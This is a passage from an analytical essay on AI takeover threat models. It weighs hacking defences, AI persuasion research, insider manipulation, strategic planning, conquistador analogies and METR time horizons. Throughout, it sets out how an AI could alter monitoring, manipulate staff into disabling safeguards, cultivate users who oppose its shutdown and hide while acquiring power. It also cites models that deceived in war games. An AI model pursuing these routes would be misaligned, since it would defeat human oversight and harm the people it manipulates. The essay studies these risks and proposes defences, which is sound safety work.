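The force an AI could gain by hacking depends on what people have built. Robots break down, and drones run out of batteries and ammunition. Until machines can mine, manufacture and repair without human workers, an AI with a stolen robot army would have to make people keep the army supplied. Hacking skill that would be far from enough for a takeover in 2026 could therefore be enough in a later decade if armies and factories are much more automated by then.

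### Finding flaws faster than attackers do

Defenders have the same AI models as many attackers, and sometimes better ones. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part in Glasswing, estimated that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in less than three weeks. Amazon's cloud business found more to improve in some of its best-tested software. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

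If fixes kept outpacing new flaws, software would approach Garfinkel and Dafoe's defensive saturation, where even a highly skilled attacker finds nothing left to exploit. But a fix protects only the computers whose owners install it. If a million computers are vulnerable and half of those still unpatched receive the fix each month, 125,000 are still open to attack after three months. Some factory equipment and old medical devices may never receive a fix. Publishing a fix can also help attackers work out what the flaw was.

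The delay comes partly from work that people still have to do. A British government trial used AI to look for flaws in departments' systems, and the departments fixed all the critical ones. But according to Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications*, human experts still had to check the findings, decide which were urgent and manage the repairs. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a senior NCSC official argues that defenders can't yet let AI act as freely as attackers can. A criminal loses little if an AI agent crashes the wrong computer, but the same mistake at a hospital could kill a patient. Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also slow defenders down, as Hugging Face found when models refused to help it.

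### Proof and isolation

Patching removes flaws one at a time, whereas formal verification aims to rule out whole classes of them by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. Verification has traditionally been far too slow for most software. The seL4 operating system kernel, an early success, took 20 person-years to verify. AI models that write proofs could make verification much faster.

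Proofs that a computer can check could help against the danger Shulman describes, because a small checking program confirms each step, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote them. People still have to trust the checker and the machine it runs on, and make sure that the theorem covers what they care about.

That last condition is hard to meet. A proof might show, for example, that a software library can't cause a memory error on any input up to a certain size. It would not cover larger inputs, other kinds of error or the programs that use the library. It also would not have stopped the summer's simpler break-ins, because these exploited basic weaknesses in how people had set up and protected their systems. Verification is more promising for a few small, critical programs, such as those that record an AI's actions or cut off its access, than for a company's whole network.

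Isolation can protect a system even from flaws that nobody has found, because it keeps the attacker from reaching them. It can fail if people carry files or equipment across the gap, as Stuxnet showed by reaching a plant that was not connected to the internet. Isolation still makes an attack slower and harder to steer. The machine in Ghana survived NotPetya only because it happened to be offline, which took no skill or planning.

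The simplest isolated defence is a switch that a person has to operate by hand, such as a manual power cut-off in a data centre. Hacking can't weaken it directly, just as it can't weaken the guard with a physical key in the earlier example. But the switch only helps if staff have a reason to use it, and they may not see one if the AI has altered the monitoring. Some of the monitoring therefore also has to run on equipment that the AI can't reach.

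## Could manipulation alone be enough?

People work in every layer of defence. They read the alerts, approve the purchases and decide whether a warning is serious. A manual cut-off switch protects a data centre from a hacker only if somebody is willing to pull it. A guard with a physical key can stop even the best hacker, but might open the door if told a good enough story. The operators at Chernobyl switched off safeguards, and an AI that could persuade people to do the same would exploit a weakness that all the layers share.

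People also have hands, laboratories, armies and the legal right to give orders, all of which software lacks. Dictators rule because other people use force for them, which is the best reason to think that manipulation could be decisive. But most dictators needed years to gain power, rose in full view of their rivals and had real rewards to share with their supporters. Manipulation also adds only human abilities, so an AI that won over every virologist would gain only the skills that virologists already have.

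*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which gets round a person's ability to reason, from rational persuasion, which offers evidence and lets the person judge it. The distinction matters morally, but both count here because either can get a guard to open the door.

An AI could use influence in three ways. It could slightly shift the opinions of millions of people, perhaps enough to elect politicians who oppose restrictions on AI. It could win over a few people with authority or access, such as a system administrator or a general. Or it could spend months becoming someone's trusted friend or adviser, so that they defend it when others want to switch it off. Shifting mass opinion can produce a friendlier government, but it doesn't put the AI in charge. Winning over an administrator may give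 the AI a lot of power at once, but the administrator has to do something specific and probably forbidden.

### What would count as super-persuasion?

Super-persuasion, the extreme case, is the ability to reliably convince most people of any view in one conversation. This would come close to being a decisive capability. An AI that had it could defeat the human part of each layer in turn, including the people sent to shut it down, as long as it could reach them and they listened.

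A convincing test would have the AI try to persuade a random sample of people of views they firmly reject. Most of those people would have to change their minds after one conversation, act on their new views even though this left them clearly worse off, and still hold those views after a colleague argued against them. None of the experiments described below meets all these conditions.

In the best-known attempt to test something similar, a person played the AI. In the early 2000s, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the role of an AI locked inside a computer and held typed conversations with people who were sure they would never let it out. He persuaded them to release it in three of five games. The transcripts are secret, and a player who releases an imaginary AI loses at most a bet. Still, the games suggest that being certain you will refuse gives you little protection against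 persuasion.

### What one conversation does to an opinion

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved people about 12 points further than a control group. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

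The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

An earlier experiment had seemed to show that personal information mattered more, but its results were later corrected. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Its advantage was not statistically significant on the topics where people held the strongest opinions. A 2026 *Author Correction* reported an error in the comparison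 of GPT-4 with and without the details. The corrected difference was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that the details gave GPT-4 its advantage.

Most of those human opponents had no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against much stronger ones, including canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations and four world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

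| Persuader | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

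Among people who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Someone who was only slightly opposed had to move just a few points to change sides, so the 48% figure makes the AI seem closer to super-persuasion than it was. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

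More capable models tend to persuade better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* estimates that ten times as much computing power for training adds about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling a 12-point effect through scale alone would take seven or eight tenfold increases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports a strong link between general capability and persuasive success, and notes that weaker models often hardened people's original views. But the best results rose only from about 12 points in the 2025 study to about 14 in the contest with debaters. The two studies used different issues, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they show no sign of the leap that models made in hacking.

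### From opinions to actions

An AI that relies on manipulation to get past a defence needs somebody to act, and changing people's opinions may not be the best way to make them act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested models on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions that required a name and email address to sign. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting people to sign.

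Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Similarly, an AI looking for help inside an organisation may not have to convert a loyal employee if it can find one who already half agrees with it but has never acted on that view.

The canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on what participants gave from another bonus about four and a half months later.

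Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model's ability to influence people's choices about investments, health supplements and public policy. The test covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, including a comparison group that read one-sided information cards. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where one version was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from the other two countries. A super-persuader would have to succeed on any subject with nearly anyone, but this model's success varied with the subject and the audience.

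The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, such tactics appeared in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for a version that had only a hidden goal. Yet in most comparisons the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally. Appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less success, and attempts to make people distrust their surroundings with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, because the model may have tried harder with people who were already resisting.

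All these actions had low stakes. Signing a petition or giving up a pound is very different from breaking a rule when you could lose your job for it. Researchers can't ethically persuade real officials to betray their duties, so the evidence on that is likely to remain indirect.

### Reaching millions of people

Most of these studies paid participants to sit through an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

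The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers tested a single, openly persuasive conversation on another group. It moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

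The chatbot had few opportunities to influence people. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw an argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Those who saw one changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

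The number of people an AI can reach therefore limits mass persuasion more than its skill does. If 5% of voters had a conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, the total vote would move by about one point, and by less if the election were months away. That can decide a close election, but an opposing campaign could use AI too, and these experiments didn't include a rival speaker.

People who don't know they are in a study might be easier to influence. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites a controversial Swiss study that used AI covertly and changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. The researchers posted on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, so its members were unusually open to argument.

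Even a large shift in opinion would leave the AI far from takeover. If the AI swayed an election, the new government would still control the army and could later turn against it. Mass persuasion could make other routes to takeover easier, for example by weakening support for safety rules, but somebody would still have to hand over power.

### Reaching the right person

Average effects matter less for an AI that needs to manipulate only one administrator. If 2% of people would do what it asks, and it could approach 100 people without consequences, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one who would comply. Fraudsters already approach many people because most recipients delete their messages.

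Repeated attempts are less likely to work against guarded organisations. If each refusal carries a 10% chance that somebody reports the approach and the defenders stop the AI, the AI has only a 17% chance of ever succeeding, according to the formula from the discussion of repeated attempts. If that 10% chance is instead 0.1%, the AI succeeds about 95% of the time. So training staff to report odd requests may protect an organisation more than training them to resist arguments.

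The AI could make the wrong action look like a person's duty, so it may not have to persuade anyone to betray theirs. In 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the company's finance chief and the other colleagues were all fakes. The original email had made the employee suspicious, but the call removed those doubts.

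People will go surprisingly far to obey someone they take to be in charge. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, 65% of participants in one version obeyed an experimenter's orders to give another person what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. When the experimenter gave the orders by telephone, only about 20% obeyed to the end. An AI without a body would usually have to give orders remotely too, but if a fifth of the people it contacted obeyed, that might be more than enough.

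Staff at AI companies are obvious targets for manipulation, because they have access to the models and talk to them every day. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) expected attacks of this kind to succeed within a few years unless companies prepared for them, but thought the models of the time probably couldn't sustain a serious campaign.

Winning over one person may not be enough to defeat layered defences. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a conscious person, and he argued its case inside the company and then in public. His managers disagreed, Google dismissed him, and LaMDA gained nothing. But Lemoine acted openly, and someone who kept quiet and had access to the right systems might have achieved more.

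### Building loyalty over months

Human spies and fraudsters often take months to win someone's trust, and an AI could do this with very many people at once. Nobody has tested how far a loyal user would go. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first month. The hidden campaign had a larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot than on those who did not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Twelve weeks with a research chatbot is a mild test compared with years of confiding in the same companion.

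Some users have already grown very attached to AI models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many people protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. This shows, on a small scale, how users' attachment could help an AI avoid being shut down. But the protest only delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT until the following February.

Loyalty could make the other routes more effective. A person who has followed an AI's advice for two years, and done well from it, has a sensible reason to trust its next piece of advice. A gradual manipulator is hard to spot because it may behave exactly like a good adviser until it exploits that trust. But building trust takes time, and the AI would have to stay in contact with the right people through software updates, job changes and replacement by newer models.

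### How organisations can defend themselves

A long-standing defence is to require two people to agree. American missile crews, for example, need two officers to carry out a launch. If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each person and their decisions are independent, it has a 4% chance of persuading both. But if both people read the same AI-written briefing, their decisions are not independent. A single false report could convince them both, which raises the chance back towards 20%. This is the common-cause problem again. The second person helps most when they have a separate source of information and can refuse without being punished.

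Checking through a separate channel works well against impersonation. A call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the Arup fraud. In another 2024 case, a Ferrari executive got a call from someone imitating the chief executive's voice. He asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. An AI that had also broken into the phone system and read both men's messages might have passed, so combining manipulation with hacking would make an AI much harder to stop. Such checks also do nothing against an AI that gives its real name and argues well.

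Slowing the conversation would remove some of the AI's advantage. An organisation could limit how much an AI may write to someone about to make an important decision, since human debaters matched the AI once it had to write at human length and speed. It could also require a delay before any irreversible action, because much of the effect of persuasion fades within a month. But an AI that could keep talking to the person during the delay might renew the effect, and an emergency leaves no time to wait.

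AI advisers could help people keep up. No official can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, but another AI could check most of them and point out what the first one had omitted. The adviser then becomes a target, and it could also manipulate the official who trusts it. An adviser built on the same model as the attacker might share its aims or repeat its errors.

Warnings are the easiest defence to add, and good experiments support them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of 3,208 Americans that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may select their facts. This short warning roughly halved the change in their opinions without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally. If a warning also halved the chance of persuading each person under a two-person rule, from 20% to 10%, the chance of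 persuading both would fall from 4% to 1%.

The content of the warning matters. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the kind of notice European law has required since August, telling people that they are talking to an AI. It made no difference among 1,500 British adults, because nearly all of them already knew. Showing them the chatbot's instructions to persuade cut the chatbot's persuasive effect from 12.6 points to 6.3. A hostile AI would be unlikely to publish its instructions, but people can be given a general warning even if the AI is dishonest.

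Warnings don't always work, though. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and warning them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. People may resist being steered on questions of values but still be persuaded by evidence. That openness to evidence is usually good, but it also means that a warning may fail against an AI whose false evidence looks sound.

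Outsiders can also look for persuasion, because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could regularly ask public chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. This should detect a campaign aimed at millions of people, but it would miss a single private conversation with the head of a laboratory.

Rules also protect an organisation less well against its own leaders. A technician can't waive the two-person rule, but a chief executive or a president may be able to change it, dismiss the person who objects and order staff to connect the AI to more systems. An AI that had won over only the leader would still have to deal with the advisers, courts and rivals who can resist that leader, but it would be advising the person who runs the defences instead of trying to get past them from outside.

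## Could superior planning be enough without other exceptional skills?

A plan causes harm only if somebody carries it out, whereas a hacker can shut down a power grid and a biologist can make a virus. Planning works by combining people, money and ordinary skills in the right order, so even a brilliant planner depends on what it can get others to do.

This dependence makes planning unusually flexible, even though it looks like a weakness. A guard with a physical key stops a hacker because hacking doesn't open mechanical locks. A planner could hire somebody who has a key, look for a route that avoids the guard, or wait until the owners replace the guard with a networked camera.

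### Getting the missing skills from others

Suppose an AI plans better than anyone alive but hacks, persuades and does science only as well as a competent professional. Hiring people is the fastest way to add to those skills. If the AI had money, it could have a programmer or a laboratory technician working for it within days, perhaps on a task that looked harmless by itself. Splitting up the work hides its purpose, but someone still has to fit the pieces together, and any worker who learns too much could expose the plan.

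Trading can get the AI things that nobody sells openly, such as a government's protection. It takes longer, because the other side will ask what the AI wants and may look for a better offer elsewhere. An alliance with a political or military faction could bring legal authority and even soldiers, but it could take years to produce results. Such an alliance also carries the most risk for the AI, which would take on the faction's enemies and might be switched off by the faction after it wins.

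Waiting is the plan least likely to expose the AI, and people may build more robots and give AI more authority in the meantime. But developers replace their models often. Anthropic released one version of Mythos in September 2026 and the next in November. If an AI had a 3% chance each month of being retired or found out, its chance of lasting three years would be about one in three.

The AI could also use other AI systems. Anyone can now download a model that hacks about as well as the best models of last summer, so the AI may not need to recruit a human hacker. As these models improve, an AI that excels only at planning could become nearly as dangerous as one that excels at everything.

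None of these methods would give the AI a skill that nobody has. It could hire virologists, but not superhuman ones. It would have to win by combining existing skills better than its opponents do, and by doing so secretly. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which opponents could neutralise if they found out. A nuclear arsenal is public in this sense, but a takeover plan is usually covert, so a single informer could do more harm to a planner than to the owner of a weapon.

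### Better strategy than any human group

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that planning would be enough if the AI were "strategically superhuman", meaning better at real-world strategy than the best human groups. Such an AI would know which skills it lacked and how to get them. It could think of any obstacle that people could, and it would predict how defenders would react and hold back until its chances were good.

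If "better at strategy" means more likely to win from any starting position, the conclusion that superior planning is enough is true by definition, as with the single domain theorem. In the ordinary sense, a better strategist only makes better use of what it has. A chess engine beats every human player from the usual starting position, but it would lose to a competent amateur if it began with only a king and a pawn. An AI under close supervision might have no winning plan, and if it were a good strategist, it would realise that. Nobody knows how large a disadvantage in money, weapons and legal power superior planning could overcome.

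*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), suggests why a small lead in planning could suddenly matter a great deal. It describes planning depth as the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably judge the consequences. Some attractive moves are traps whose harm appears only several decisions later. If the harm appears at the eighth decision, an AI that sees ten decisions ahead can set the trap for defenders who see six ahead, but not for defenders who see eight. The AI's advantage therefore grows in jumps, as its planning depth passes that of its opponents and the depth at which the harm from common traps appears.

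Pruet and colleagues write about rival nations and treat superhuman strategy as an open question. Defenders can also avoid some traps without seeing them. For example, a rule against connecting any AI to nuclear launch systems protects people who can't work out how a particular connection would hurt them, as long as they follow it even when an exception looks attractive.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

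Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems would not need superhuman skill. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do working remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

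People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to behave well while they look for a safe "headquarters", perhaps a property that human allies officially own. There they could make money, develop weapons and build military equipment. He compares them to a population that avoids local uprisings that would fail and waits for a chance to revolt together.

A large quantity of output may not be enough. Pruet and colleagues estimate that America's AI chips could already produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written. They add that either AI is not yet capable enough for output on that scale to change the foundations of national power, or nobody has found out how to use it to do so. Their paper dates from February 2026 and models have improved since, but it suggests that a huge amount of competent work does not by itself produce a strategy.

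The usual objection is that the argument assumes coordination. Karnofsky openly asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. This assumes both that the systems would want to do so and that 100 million copies could keep a plan secret, which no human group of that size has ever done. If each copy had a one in a million chance of giving the plan away, defenders could expect about 100 disclosures.

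Copies of one model might coordinate better than people because they are so alike. Each could guess what the others would do, so they might need few messages. In AISI's summer tests, agents in separate runs reused accounts that another agent had left behind, a crude form of cooperation without a shared plan. But similarity also helps defenders, who can test one copy thousands of times to learn how the rest will probably behave. The copies would also face rival companies' models, unless those joined the plot. Karnofsky's scenario replaces superhuman skill with superhuman numbers and very good coordination, so it is not an example of ordinary planning being enough.

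### Does a noisy world reward long-term planning?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will have its smallest advantage in long-term strategy because the world is too unpredictable. A powerful weather model easily beats a simple rule of thumb for tomorrow's forecast, but neither can predict much about a particular day next year. They expect decisions involving many people over many years to be similar, with extra intelligence adding little beyond some point.

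Barak and Edelman contrast an AI engineer with an AI chief executive. People can test an engineer's bridge design before they build it, but they can't tell whether a ten-year company strategy is good until they have followed it. They therefore expect AI to excel at short-term work such as engineering and hacking. A scheming AI would have to beat people who use these systems to write code, find intruders and compare options, which is much harder than beating people on their own.

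Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above and mayors about 0.6, although the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

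This evidence is weak. The chief executives' average scores rose with company size, from about 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, which suggests that intelligence does help. Boards also choose leaders for their experience and connections. And human scores can't show what a planner far outside the human range would achieve.

A planner also doesn't have to predict events years ahead if it can revise its plan every day. Unpredictability then helps whichever side notices changes sooner and has kept more options open, which could well be the AI. Barak and Edelman's comparison with AI-assisted people has a similar problem, which they mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since engines became much stronger, presumably because the human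 would no longer add anything. If business or military strategy went the same way, organisations that let AI decide would beat those that only took its advice, and more organisations would hand over control.

Barak and Edelman's argument about training has held up better in some areas than in others. When an AI learns by trial and error and finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, long tasks give it little to learn from. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one in 200 attempts at a fifty-step task succeeds. When they wrote, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. It has since produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can repeat a coup thousands of times to learn which plans work.

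### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes three apparent examples, from the early sixteenth century, of clever strategy beating enormous numbers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an Aztec empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean but failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

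Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer large parts of the world with better, but not vastly better, technology and cunning than its enemies. He thinks much of the conquerors' cunning came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. An AI might get a similar advantage from intelligence.

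Disease is the most common alternative explanation. Smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor and weakened the capital before Cortés's final siege, though it also killed his local allies and reached the city only after its people had driven him out in 1520. The Incas were suffering from both an epidemic and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo points out that Afonso succeeded without either, which is good evidence that disease doesn't explain everything. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and the two conquests that most resemble a takeover both happened during epidemics.

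Local allies mattered at least as much. Cortés attacked the capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings in allies for the next battle. In the discussion afterwards, a commenter noted that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites and kept the existing system of tribute. An AI might similarly rule through existing governments, which would spare it from running a country itself.

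It is uncertain how much credit Spanish strategy deserves, partly because much of the story comes from the conquerors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the conquerors presented their violence as a just war. They also had reason to play down what their allies did.

Weapons are the biggest problem for the analogy, because the Spaniards had steel, horses and guns. Kokotajlo considers this advantage real but modest, since many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour and plenty of them died in battle. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. For an AI that excels only at planning, the opposite case matters more. Cortés would almost certainly have failed if he had kept all his cunning but had no soldiers, swords or horses. The conquests show how much strategy can increase the power of a small armed force, but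 an AI that existed only as software would first have to acquire such a force.

An AI's potential allies would also know more than Cortés's did. The peoples who joined him could not have known that Spain would later subjugate them, but any general considering an alliance with an AI can read about what happened to them. Some might still take the risk to gain an advantage over a rival.

### What time horizons measure

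The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that an AI is predicted to complete half the time. In March 2025 the longest 50% horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years.

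The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

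As METR (2026) explained in January, a 27-hour horizon describes how much human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and the AI usually works much faster than a person. It therefore doesn't mean that the AI can pursue a plan unsupervised for 27 hours. A 50% success rate is also too low for a long secret operation. An AI that had to complete six such tasks in a row, about a month's work for a person, would succeed only 1.6% of the time unless it could recover from its failures.

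The tasks also leave out much of what makes strategy hard. Most involve software, where nobody is trying to stop the AI and it doesn't have to keep an ally loyal. Models do worse when the work requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be strongest where people can check its work, although METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

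Ordinary office work may be harder for AI than the tests suggest, and a takeover would probably be messier than office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the chart-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

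### Running a business and playing at war

Business simulations come closer to strategy because early mistakes have later consequences. In 2025, the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending-machine business for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model earned more on average than the human who tried it, but some of its runs collapsed, for example after it misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. Anthropic then let a model run a real shop in its office. Staff talked it into giving discounts, and the shop lost money. Today's models are much more capable, so these results are a poor guide to how well AI would do now, but they show that long plans can fail through small misunderstandings and that a planner has to cope with people who want something from it.

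In war games, planners also face opponents who lie. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play both sides of simulated nuclear crises. The models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and reasoned about what their rivals believed. One seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all three models readily crossed nuclear thresholds.

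*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models handled a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing among 27 options, from negotiation to war. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, and none calmed the crisis.

An AI can deceive a rival and guess its beliefs but still have a bad strategy. Payne's models played against other models, so the games can't show whether they would have outwitted experienced officials. A habit of escalating suddenly would be a serious fault in an AI attempting takeover, because an early attack would reveal it while people could still respond. The board game Diplomacy gives a better idea of how AI compares with people, because players have to win allies and decide when to betray them. An AI reached human level at it in 2022. But Diplomacy has fixed rules and only seven players, who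 all start with armed forces.

### When a person supplies the plan

The roles could also be reversed, with a person making the plan and an AI that can't plan at all supplying one exceptional skill. The Stuxnet worm had no aims of its own. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years preparing the attack, and the worm did what no saboteur could easily have done by hand.

A human planner already has much of what an AI would have to acquire, such as a body, a legal identity, a bank account and perhaps a laboratory or an army. So an AI helping such a person could be less capable overall and still do enormous harm. Barak and Edelman recommend building powerful AI systems that have only short-term goals, because such systems would not plot to take over. That could protect people from the AI's own plans, but it would also give human planners better tools. Barak and Edelman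 acknowledge that such misuse is a real danger, separate from the one they discuss.

People are in some ways easier to stop than an AI system. Police can arrest them, the threat of punishment deters many of them, and their instructions to an AI may leave records. One person can direct only so many operations at once. But pimpale notes that whether a weapon is usable depends on who holds it. A democratic government would never release a pathogen that killed 99% of people, while a terrorist group might.

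If the person succeeded, the result might be a catastrophe or a dictatorship, but it would not be an AI takeover as long as the person stayed in charge. Control could gradually pass to the AI, however. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. A leader who followed an AI's advice at every step would stop making the plans well before others noticed, and perhaps before the leader did.

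## Could scientific skill be enough, through new weapons or better AI?

An AI that excelled only at science could create new skills instead of just combining existing ones, as a planner does. It could try to invent a weapon that works in a way nobody has thought of. Guards, firewalls and vaccine stockpiles might be useless against such a weapon, because people build defences against the weapons they know about. The AI could also do research on AI itself, and so acquire the abilities it lacked.

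### Machines the size of bacteria

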